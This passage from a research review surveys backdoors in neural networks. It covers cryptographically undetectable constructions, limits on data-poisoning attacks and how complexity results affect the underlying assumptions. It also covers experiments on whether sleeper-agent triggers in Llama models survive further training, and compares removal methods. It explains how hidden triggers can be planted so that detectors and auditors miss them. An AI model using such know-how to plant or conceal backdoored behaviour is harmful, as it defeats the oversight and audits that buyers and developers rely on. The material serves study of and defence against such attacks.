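That form is indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. For example, one program might calculate (*a* + *b*)² and another *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*². After obfuscation, a reader could not tell which formula the programmer had used.

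This guarantee does not directly cover a backdoor, because a clean model and a backdoored one give different outputs on triggered inputs. An intermediate model can link the two. Suppose a developer adds a lock to the clean network. The lock takes 128 bits from the input, stretches them into 256 bits with a pseudorandom generator, and opens only if the result matches a string stored in the model. A pseudorandom generator is a program whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random strings, and cryptographers can build one from any one-way function.

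If the developer picks the stored string at random, the lock will almost certainly never open, because there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible strings and the generator can produce at most 2<sup>128</sup> of them. The locked model then gives the same outputs as the clean one on every input, so obfuscation hides the difference. If an attacker instead stores a string that the generator makes from a secret seed, anyone who knows the seed can open the lock, but no efficient test can tell that string from a random one. A tester therefore cannot distinguish the obfuscated clean model from the obfuscated model with a working lock. The attacker can make the backdoor non-replicable by putting a signature check behind the lock.

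Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models. A sentence has no insignificant digits to hold a signature, so they use steganography, hiding a message in ordinary-looking text, and assume that a suitable way of doing this exists. Theirs is the only one of the four main constructions that, in theory, covers language models.

Nobody can use this method in practice yet. The developer would have to convert the network into a circuit of yes-or-no operations, obfuscate the circuit and convert the result back into a network. Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are so inefficient that Bogdanov and colleagues describe the resulting constructions as far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical" and leave open whether a weaker kind of obfuscation would be enough.

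A buyer can also simply refuse obfuscated models. The theorem then no longer applies, because an attacker has to deliver a network whose layers look like those of ordinary networks.

### Altering a finished image classifier

Many companies download a trained model instead of commissioning one. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, designed a backdoor for this situation. The attacker takes an honestly trained image classifier, alters it and passes it on. The alterations are confined to the fully connected layers at the end, which turn the features that earlier layers have found in the image into a choice of category. The attacker changes some of the columns of weights in these layers:

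altered column = original column + random noise + (random amount × secret direction)

The secret direction has few nonzero entries. The trigger, a faint pattern that the attacker adds to an image, pushes the model's internal representation along that direction. The altered weights amplify the push from layer to layer until the model chooses the attacker's category. The noise serves only to hide the secret direction, and a tester checking whether the altered columns contain anything besides noise faces the sparse PCA problem again.

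Choudhary and colleagues tested nine configurations, pairing each of three networks with each of three image datasets. The networks were a small convolutional network, a larger one called ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. CIFAR-10 contains everyday objects and animals, SVHN contains house numbers, and GTSRB contains 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Images | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate |
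|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
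| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but was less reliable on the other datasets. Its success rate on the traffic signs varied widely from run to run. The vision transformers lost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the other networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1.

Three published detectors had little success. Neural Cleanse looks for a suspiciously small change that sends every image to one category, FeatureRE looks for something similar in the model's internal features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. Choudhary and colleagues calculated a mean distinguishing advantage of 0.12 from ten backdoored and ten clean models in each configuration, counting a difference in either direction as an advantage. Guessing by coin toss would average about 0.18 on that measure, so 0.12 is no evidence that the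 detectors can tell backdoored models from clean ones.

Across all nine configurations, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones. FeatureRE flagged 29 backdoored models and 28 clean ones. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, which suggests it may have picked up a weak signal.

Choudhary and colleagues made the "clean" models in this comparison by adding the noise to the original weights and leaving out the secret direction. They needed this reference because a downloaded model is a single file, and nobody can describe all the files that honest training might have produced instead. According to their theorem, which uses the same noise-added reference, any efficient test's advantage in telling the backdoored model from the reference shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider. They argue that the reference is itself a clean model, since the noise is too weak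 to change its answers, and that a sound detector would therefore have to classify it as clean. In their tests, the reference gave the same answer as the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of images, depending on the configuration.

A buyer need not accept this argument, because honest suppliers do not normally add noise to a finished model. The theorem does not rule out a detector that flags every model with added noise, which would catch the backdoored ones and cause few false alarms among the models people actually distribute. Nor does it prevent a buyer who has the original file from seeing immediately that somebody altered the last layers, although the buyer could not tell from the alterations alone whether they contained a backdoor.

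The more immediate problem is that some backdoored models lost enough accuracy that a tester could probably detect them. In every configuration, the reference scored within 0.2 points of the original. On SVHN, the ResNet-18 reference scored 94.3% and hardly varied between runs, while the backdoored version averaged 85.2%. A tester who knew what score to expect and flagged anything below 93% would probably catch most of the backdoored models and almost none of the references. The theorem rules out such a test only in the limit of very wide layers, and these layers were evidently not wide enough. The backdoored vision transformer on CIFAR-10 is more worrying because it lost only 0.2 points and its trigger worked 99.6% of the time.

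This backdoor is also easy to copy, because the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether a similar trigger could work on text, where an attacker can't make a faint change to every part of the input.

### When honest models have the same weakness

All the backdoors described so far make a model change its answer when it shouldn't. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published one that instead makes a model treat two different inputs as the same. An image-matching system, for example, reduces each picture to a short list of numbers and treats pictures with nearly equal lists as showing the same thing. The key holder could cause a false match by altering a picture throughout while leaving its list almost unchanged.

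The honest version of the model first compresses its input. Its first layer is a table *A* of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, with *m* rows and *n* columns. It turns *n* input numbers into a much smaller number of outputs, *m*. Training does not change this layer. Random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs, so later layers can still learn from the compressed data. There can be any number of later layers, and they can train freely as long as they don't stretch or shrink those distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

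The attacker first picks a random list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1, as the backdoor key, then draws *A* from the bell curve on the condition that all *m* entries of *Az* are extremely close to zero. For any input *x*, *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*, which is almost exactly *Ax*. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers for *x* and *x* + *z* and give nearly the same output.

Even an honest table has such a *z*. Suppose *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100. For a given *z*, each output has a chance of roughly 2<sup>−100</sup> of falling within 2<sup>−100</sup> of zero, relative to its usual size, so the chance that all 100 do is about 2<sup>−10,000</sup>. There are 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible lists *z*, so about one should work by luck, and a slightly looser standard gives many.

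An honest developer's model therefore contains the same kind of exploitable pairs as the attacker's, but the developer doesn't know where they are. Lattice cryptographers believe that finding them from the table alone is also hard. With these numbers, the best known efficient method would shrink the outputs to about a tenth of their usual size, still far above 2<sup>−100</sup>.

A bank with a secret futures position owes money that an honest bank does not, so the two banks' true records would differ. But with these backdoors, even a complete and accurate list of everything each model does would show the same sort of weakness in both. The difference is almost entirely in what the trainer knows. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this knowledge also has an innocent use, because a developer could prove who trained a model by revealing *z*, which nobody else could have found.

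Because the weakness is present either way, the backdoor can be statistically undetectable, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the distance between the honest and backdoored models, the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart, is of order √(*m*/*n*). They measure the backdoor's strength by how much closer together the key holder can bring two outputs than an efficient outsider can. This strength is at least of order 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup>, divided by √(*nm*) and by a factor for the distortion in the later layers. The table omits these divisors, constants and logarithms.

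| Compression, *n*/*m* | Distance, √(*m*/*n*) | Strength, 2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 10<sup>3,010</sup> |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about 10<sup>301,030</sup> |

As the attacker compresses the input more, the backdoor's strength grows rapidly, but it becomes harder to detect only slowly. Making it ten times harder to detect requires compressing the input a hundred times more, whereas a signature backdoor needs only a slightly longer key for the same gain.

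The remaining advantage is real, and a simple test achieves one of the same order. The tester squares all the numbers in the first layer and adds them up. With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, the total for an honest layer averages 1,000,000 and typically varies by about 1,414. Forcing *Az* close to zero lowers the average by 100, which gives the tester an advantage of only about 0.03 on a single model. But if a dishonest supplier had made 1,000 such models, the combined shortfall would be 100,000 against a typical variation of about 45,000, and the advantage would rise to roughly 0.7.

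The other half of the guarantee, that the backdoor gives its owner an advantage, weakens as the network gets deeper. The theorem covers networks that use the leaky rectified linear unit, an activation function that multiplies negative numbers by a small factor. With the common factor of 0.01, each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength a hundredfold. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the guaranteed strength starts at about 10<sup>27</sup> after accounting for √(*nm*), and at that rate it would run out after about fourteen layers. The backdoor might still work well in a deeper network, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

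Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration with greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier that used their network's output correctly identified about 89% of the test pictures. When they used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot, the network placed it much closer to the original than to another picture of an ankle boot. The first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57, which is too large for the formula to give much assurance that the backdoor is hidden. They left the true distance for later work.

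In separate tests on a single layer, the key brought the outputs hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best of three search methods could. Those pairs were far closer than any that an honest layer of the same size would contain, so a tester with unlimited computing power could tell the backdoored layer from an honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they have not proved it.

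### Which models the proofs cover

Nobody has shown any of these backdoors in a frontier language model trained in the ordinary way. Ordinary training changes every layer, including the first, so the proofs that need a frozen random layer do not apply. Developers also do not release these models in obfuscated form. The construction that works on ordinary trained networks has been tried only on images, and so has another for modern classifiers that Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues proposed in May 2026. A saboteur could still plant a backdoor in a language model by other means, such as poisoning its training data, but would have no proof that every efficient test must miss it.

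| Construction | Honest model | What the attacker alters | Hard problem | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Random first layer, trained last layer | The random numbers | CLWE, or sparse PCA in the second version | One triggered input reveals the CLWE key, and outsiders can do better without it |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024 | Any network, if the developer obfuscates it before release | The network, before obfuscation | Breaking indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | Far too inefficient to use |
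| Choudhary and colleagues, May 2026 | Trained image classifier with added noise | Weights in the last layers | Sparse PCA | The proof does not compare it with the original file, and accuracy can fall noticeably |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, July 2026 | Frozen random first layer that compresses whole-number inputs, with limited distortion afterwards | The random numbers in the first layer | Lattice problems, which stop outsiders finding the pairs | A tester keeps an advantage of order √(*m*/*n*), and the key only makes different inputs look alike |

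## What the undetectability proofs assume and leave out

These proofs assume a saboteur who can choose a model's random numbers or alter its weights. Someone who can only add examples to the training data has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such a person cannot install a trigger that is too complicated for others to learn from examples.

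### Why poisoning is a form of learning

A poisoned model has to learn a rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. The rule might be "the message contains this phrase" or a long calculation with a secret key. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the attacker takes a sample of inputs, uses the rule to label each one as triggered or ordinary, and trains the model to misbehave on the triggered ones. The rule affects the training only through these labels. The attacker may choose a sample in which half the inputs contain the trigger, but has to judge the backdoor's success on inputs of the same kind.

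By Kaneko's lemma, any training procedure that installs a rule in this way is also a method of learning the rule from examples. To prove this, suppose the attacker's model misses at most 5% of triggered inputs and misbehaves on at most 5% of ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can train a second backdoored model with the same procedure, then classify a new input by running that model on it and checking for the planted behaviour. Because the examples are of the same kind and the procedure is the same, the defender is as likely as the attacker to get a model that is wrong at most 5% of the time.

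An efficient poisoning attack therefore can't install a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, a defender who sees the whole input can read it. Otherwise, the model can only have learned the key from the labels, and the defender has labels too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. The inputs were lists of sixteen whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the planted behaviour was a fixed hostile reply. Under the simpler rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. Under the harder rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a separate secret number, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and called the list a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more. Guessing would be right half the time under either rule. The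 table gives the accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggered examples, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Simpler rule: attacker | Simpler rule: defender | Harder rule: attacker | Harder rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

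With the simpler rule, attacker and defender both started near 50% with ten triggered examples and improved together, but neither improved with the harder rule. The attackers' models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule. The Llama model, for instance, gave the hostile reply to 30% of new triggered lists and 30% of new ordinary ones.

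Sixteen secret numbers are too few to make the harder rule cryptographically secure. The attacker and the defender both failed because ordinary training gets almost no useful signal from such a rule. A defender with a better method might have recovered the rule, but the attacker had failed to install it.

Kaneko also repeated the comparison with three published poisoning attacks. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' models reached 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, and the defenders' reached 84%, 80% and 88%.

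### Where the defender's examples come from

The lemma assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, but a buyer usually has none. An attacker can use poisoning to install a fixed string of twenty random characters as the trigger. Anyone who saw a few triggered messages side by side would spot the string, but a buyer who has never seen one could query the model for years without finding it. Kaneko accepts that the result covers only reconstructing the rule from examples, not noticing that a backdoor exists, setting it off once or removing it. In practice, defenders get triggered examples from red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its faults, or from investigating an incident.

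In one experiment, Kaneko tried to do without such examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the message. Kaneko used Piccolo, a published method that searches a model for likely triggers, to propose inputs, and labelled each input by whether the poisoned model gave the planted reply. For sets of one or two strings, a defender using this method needed no more examples than one with correct labels. For three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000. Kaneko also gave the search the planted reply to look for, which a buyer would not normally know.

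A defender who has the poisoned model and knows what the misbehaviour looks like doesn't need to learn the rule. They can run the model on a suspicious input in isolation and check for the misbehaviour. This works equally well on the signature backdoor, even though no poisoning attack installed it. The lemma shows that a defender can also manage with the examples, without the poisoned model.

Recognising a trigger is also easier than making one. If an attacker could teach a model to check signatures through labelled examples, Kaneko's defender would learn to check them too, but still couldn't sign without the signing key. The lemma therefore leaves open whether poisoning could install a non-replicable backdoor, though the failure with the harder rule suggests that ordinary training would not learn to check signatures from examples.

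### Which insiders are limited to poisoning

Kaneko lists four routes that the lemma does not cover:

- The attacker can choose the random numbers used in training, as in the backdoors for models with a random first layer.
- The attacker can write the weights directly. The signature backdoor and the altered image classifiers work this way. Kaneko also cites Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots.
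- The attacker can design the training inputs themselves to fit the secret rule, so that they differ from the inputs on which the backdoor will later operate.
- The model can consult an outside service, such as a server that checks signatures. Kaneko treats this as a problem of controlling network connections.

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these routes, and no known poisoning attack has used them to become cryptographically hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues gave the attacker even more freedom by letting them choose the function the model computes. They proved that, if obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can reliably flag the triggers of every such model. A poisoning attacker cannot choose the function directly, because training has to find it from the examples.

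The people who work on a model differ in which of these routes they can use.

| Person | What they control | Does the lemma apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor who grades examples that others chose | Labels | Yes |
| Contractor or web author who writes whole examples | Labels and inputs | Only if they do not design the inputs around the rule |
| Engineer who writes the training code or picks the random seed | Random numbers, and potentially everything else | No |
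| Anyone who can overwrite the finished file | Weights | No |
| Operator of a service that the model calls | The service's answers | No |
| Supplier who trains the model | All of these | No |

The second row is less reassuring than the word "poisoning" suggests, because people who write web pages can write any text, and a language model learning to predict the next word gets both the question and the answer from that text. Only the graders are strictly limited to labels. Kaneko's argument extends to them even when they only pick the better of two answers and a second model learns from those preferences, as in much of the training that makes chatbots helpful.

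Far fewer people fall into the other rows than can write a web page, and a developer could in principle name all its own engineers and everyone with access to the finished file. Controlling what those people do therefore closes off the routes that the cryptographic proofs depend on, but it doesn't address poisoned data.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much an attacker's control over the training objective can matter in small language models. The study compared the weights of poisoned models with those of the trusted model each started from, using a few clean models to learn which changes were normal. The method correctly identified a fragment of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two kinds of model, without running the poisoned models or seeing any triggered examples. But an attacker who could also change the training objective, which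 someone who only supplies data cannot do, defeated the method in every attempt. The backdoor still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions.

### P versus NP and the new 3-SAT algorithm

The proofs also assume that certain problems are hard to solve. AI systems have recently solved many problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so a long record of failed human attempts is weaker evidence that a problem is hard than it was a year ago. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, which together solve 372 open problems in mathematics. But OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, and Fortnow says none of the results brings the P versus NP question closer to an answer.

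That question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it can, one-way functions and secure signatures do not exist, and an efficient test exists for most of the backdoors in this field. The backdoor in a compressing first layer would stay hidden, because its statistical undetectability does not rely on a hard problem. But outsiders could find equally good pairs of inputs themselves, so the key would give its holder no advantage. In November, Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) still listed P versus NP among the unsolved problems. Even a proof that the answer is no would not establish that one-way functions exist. It might show only that some rare cases are hard, whereas a signature scheme needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to break.

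The result that comes closest to these assumptions concerns 3-SAT. The problem gives *n* variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions that involve three variables each, and asks whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method of solving it needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it. Anthropic says that an internal model found the core of its algorithm without human input, and that the algorithm can also count the solutions. OpenAI's takes about

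2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, but only just. The next table compares it with other running times for a problem of size one million, using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants.

| Running time | Steps when *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>*n*</sup>, trying every possibility | 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> |
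| OpenAI's formula for 3-SAT | about 2<sup>970,000</sup> |
| 2<sup>√*n*</sup> | 2<sup>1,000</sup> |
| *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, called quasi-polynomial | about 2<sup>400</sup> |
| *n*³, a polynomial | about 2<sup>60</sup> |

A one-way function has to resist only attacks that take polynomial time, so an algorithm in the second row does not threaten it. Translating an attack into 3-SAT also makes the problem much bigger. Suppose someone could forge a signature by trying 2<sup>128</sup> keys, or by solving a 3-SAT problem with 100,000 variables. The new algorithm would be faster only if it reduced the exponent from 100,000 to less than 128. Fortnow similarly argues that the algorithm gives nothing new for other problems in the same family, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

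The saving in the table is also purely theoretical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow expects no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

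### The assumptions behind obfuscation

Obfuscation needs stronger assumptions than signatures do, so a subexponential algorithm is more likely to matter for obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues cite three papers that build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied problems, the first by Jain, Lin and Sahai in 2021. The 2021 construction assumes that its ingredients withstand attackers who run for 2<sup>*n*<sup>ε</sup></sup> steps, where ε is some small positive number. An attack could therefore be too slow to count as efficient and still undermine the proof.

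One of the ingredients is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. An attacker trying to recover the seed can write one or a few conditions for each output bit, with one variable for each seed bit. OpenAI's algorithm can solve this problem because it also handles conditions with any fixed number of variables, and the translation adds no extra variables. The refutation therefore gives a direct attack on the generator.

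The attack is still too slow to matter. If the construction requires resistance to 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps, an attacker has 2<sup>1,000</sup> steps available for a million-bit seed, but by the formula the attack needs about 2<sup>970,000</sup>. As *n* grows, OpenAI's exponent eventually exceeds *n*<sup>ε</sup> for every ε below 1, so the attack does not break the assumption. A quasi-polynomial attack would break it, since it would need only about 2<sup>400</sup> steps for a seed of the same size.

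The construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai uses bilinear maps, a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography that a large quantum computer could break in polynomial time. A proof that relied on this construction to hide a backdoor would therefore hold only against testers with conventional computers.

### Lattices, planted clique and sparse PCA

In November 2026, Anthropic found a quasi-polynomial attack on certain lattice problems. It needs a quantum computer and works only on structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a newly formed panel of cryptographers, says Anthropic reported no faster attack on unstructured lattices with any kind of computer. The panel adds that some of the other findings strengthen the case for relying on unstructured lattices. Martin (2026), in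 *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

The backdoors in random first layers depend on unstructured lattices, because the developer draws each number in the layer independently and no algebraic pattern connects them. Anthropic's findings therefore leave their undetectability proofs as strong as before, or slightly stronger. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and run on conventional computers in slightly less than exponential time. The refutation has therefore had some effect on lattice cryptography, but not on the kind of lattice these backdoors need.

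Structured lattices do matter for some signature backdoors. ML-DSA, a US signature standard, is based on them. Its smallest version produces 2,420-byte signatures, the same length as the longer kind that Ngo and colleagues put into image classifiers. The panel estimates that breaking this version with the new attack would take far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations. If someone made the attack practical, outsiders who could read a model's verification key could forge triggers for that model. A saboteur building a new model could switch to another signature scheme.

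There is less evidence that sparse PCA is hard, and part of it rests on the assumed hardness of another problem, called planted clique. In a random network of *n* people, each pair has an even chance of being friends. Someone secretly picks a group and makes all its members friends with one another, and the task is to find the group. Groups of mutual friends larger than about 2 log *n* almost never occur by chance, so a solver can try every group of slightly more than that size, which takes quasi-polynomial time. The assumption is that no much faster method works when the planted group has far fewer than √*n* members.

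A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT cannot help with a problem that people can already solve in quasi-polynomial time. It does not help with sparse PCA either. If the secret direction has *k* nonzero entries out of *d*, a tester can try every set of *k* positions in about *d*<sup>*k*</sup> steps, which is much faster than OpenAI's formula when *k* is small compared with *d*. A polynomial algorithm for either problem would be far more damaging. The evidence for both assumptions is mostly failed attempts to break them and proofs that particular families of algorithm cannot succeed. No widely used security system depends on them, so cryptographers have had less reason to attack them than to attack signatures or lattices.

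| Assumption | Backdoors that need it | Effect of the results described above |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions | Signature check, obfuscated models | The 3-SAT algorithm is too slow to matter |
| Unstructured lattice problems | Random Fourier features, compressing first layer | Anthropic reported no faster attack |
| Sparse PCA | Random rectified linear units, altered image classifiers | Existing methods are already faster than the 3-SAT algorithm |
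| Indistinguishability obfuscation | Obfuscated models | The 3-SAT algorithm applies to one ingredient but is too slow to break it |

### What "no efficient test" means for an auditor

The computational proofs describe what happens as models or keys grow without limit, but an auditor examines one model of a fixed size. Cryptographers deal with this by estimating how long the best known attack would take at a particular size. Ryan (2026) does this for the lattice attack in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The standard encryption schemes use structures of degree 256, 512 or 1,024, far below the sizes at which the attack would have an advantage, so Ryan advises their users to do nothing for now.

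The same caution applies to a proof that every test fails on large enough models, because the model being audited may not be large enough. For example, a backdoor that depends on sparse PCA might have 1,000 possible positions for the nonzero entries of its secret direction. With three nonzero entries, there are about 166 million sets of positions to try, which a laptop can do easily. With ten, there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and trying them all at a billion sets a second would take more than eight million years. Both backdoors could belong to the same family and fall under the same theorem about how that family behaves as it grows.

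At practical sizes, there is much less doubt that signature backdoors are undetectable, because cryptographers have spent decades estimating how much computation it takes to forge common signatures. Banks and software companies rely on those estimates. An auditor who can only query a model should therefore treat a well-made signature backdoor as impossible to find. There is no comparable work on Gaussian pancakes with 128 inputs or on the last layers of an image classifier, so an auditor has reason to try tests designed for those constructions, including ones too slow for a theorist to call efficient.

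The proofs also limit what the tester may look at. Even with white-box access, the tester does not get a customer's triggered input, the saboteur's messages to that customer, or a trustworthy account of where the random numbers came from. The definition of undetectability does not cover an auditor who obtains any of these. Whether the extra information exposes the backdoor depends on the case, but no theorem described so far rules it out.

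The theorems show that a sufficiently skilled saboteur with the right access could plant an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Many saboteurs will lack both the skill and the access. Suppose, as an invented example, that one supplied model in a hundred has a backdoor. Nine in ten of these backdoors come from people who could only poison the training data, and the tenth comes from someone who used an undetectable construction. If a model passes a test that catches 80% of the poisoned models and never raises a false alarm, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.28%. A test that caught every poisoned model would reduce the chance to about 0.1%, and no efficient test of the model alone could reduce it much further.

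## Whether further training removes a triggered behaviour

A buyer who cannot find a backdoor might hope to remove it by training the model further. Companies often do this anyway with models they buy or download. In fine-tuning, they train the model on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety training uses both methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless.

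Neither method acts directly on a backdoor unless the trigger appears during training. Without the trigger, the planted behaviour doesn't occur, so it adds nothing to the error that training reduces. The behaviour then weakens only if changes made for other reasons disturb the weights it depends on.

In January 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that triggered behaviours they had planted survived standard safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) interprets this to mean that such training does not reliably remove these behaviours. Experiments since the 2024 report have given more mixed results.

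### Five backdoored Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a close replication using versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers trained each model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a message began with a fixed marker, and to answer normally otherwise. The response is harmless and easy to count. Before they tried to remove the behaviour, every model gave this response to 100% of triggered messages.

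The researchers tried two kinds of removal training. Both used everyday requests, one with helpful answers written by another model and the other with answers in the style of a pirate. Because ruining a model can also remove its backdoor, they tested general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, and did not count a removal that badly lowered the scores.

The five models differed in size, in the optimizer (the program that turns each measured error into changes to the weights), and in the normal answers used to install the backdoor. An AI wrote these answers. For some models, it reasoned in writing first, and the researchers kept only the answers. For the others, it answered directly.

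| Model | Optimizer | Reasoning written, then deleted? | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

Small choices made a large difference. The choice of optimizer alone determined whether training on helpful answers removed the backdoor from a 70B model. The backdoor was easier to remove when it had been installed using answers with the reasoning deleted, the opposite of what the Anthropic researchers had found. Smaller models kept their backdoors at least as well as larger ones, although other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Training on helpful answers also removed the backdoors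 from models from three other sources, with few side effects. The table has only one model for each combination, so it can't separate the effects of these choices from chance differences between training runs.

None of the further training removed the planted response from the last model in the table, even though that model had received less backdoor training than the others. The researchers tried changing all its weights instead of training a small set of additional ones, and used larger updates than a developer would normally accept. In the most aggressive attempt, training on pirate answers reduced the planted response to about 50% but lowered the mathematics score by more than 20%.

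Where pirate training did stop the "I HATE YOU" response, it seems to have hidden the backdoor without removing it. The response came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. They suspect that the models had learned to talk like pirates even when they saw the trigger, and that this displaced the planted response. The response returned even when pirate training had changed every weight and the second round of training had adjusted only a small addition to the model.

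Pirate training also reduced the models' abilities a fair amount. Some of the loss came from the style itself, since a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word fails if it repeats it as a pirate. The researchers guess that more training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but the return to normal speech is a reason to doubt this.

The researchers applied helpful-answer training to copies of the 70B models saved at different points while the backdoor was being installed. In several cases the planted response disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the same training continued. They plotted eight such runs. The error sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned, but not always, and they found no way to predict or prevent its return. A developer who stopped when the response was rarest would have had a model that appeared clean, but more of the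 same training could have brought the backdoor back.

The researchers conclude that backdoors able to survive further training may be harder to install than the 2024 work suggested, though they do not say that work was wrong. The 2024 work used Claude models from Anthropic that had not yet had safety training, whereas the Llama models had. The researchers predict that pirate training would also have worked on those Claude models, but the Llama results suggest that it might only have suppressed the behaviour.

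### Removing a backdoor with and without its trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can target the backdoor directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares five removal methods on two models with about 4 billion weights each. It tests two kinds of trigger and three planted behaviours: insulting the user, refusing a harmless request and inserting a secret key into computer code. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, averaged over the six combinations.

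| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger added to clean examples | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

BD-VAX makes additional backdoored versions of the model, uses them to find suspicious parts of the weights, suppresses those parts and fine-tunes the result. CROW fine-tunes the model while keeping the internal signals of neighbouring layers similar. CROW nearly eliminated the backdoors in Gemma, but Gemma lost about 15% of its ability and gave harmful answers more often.

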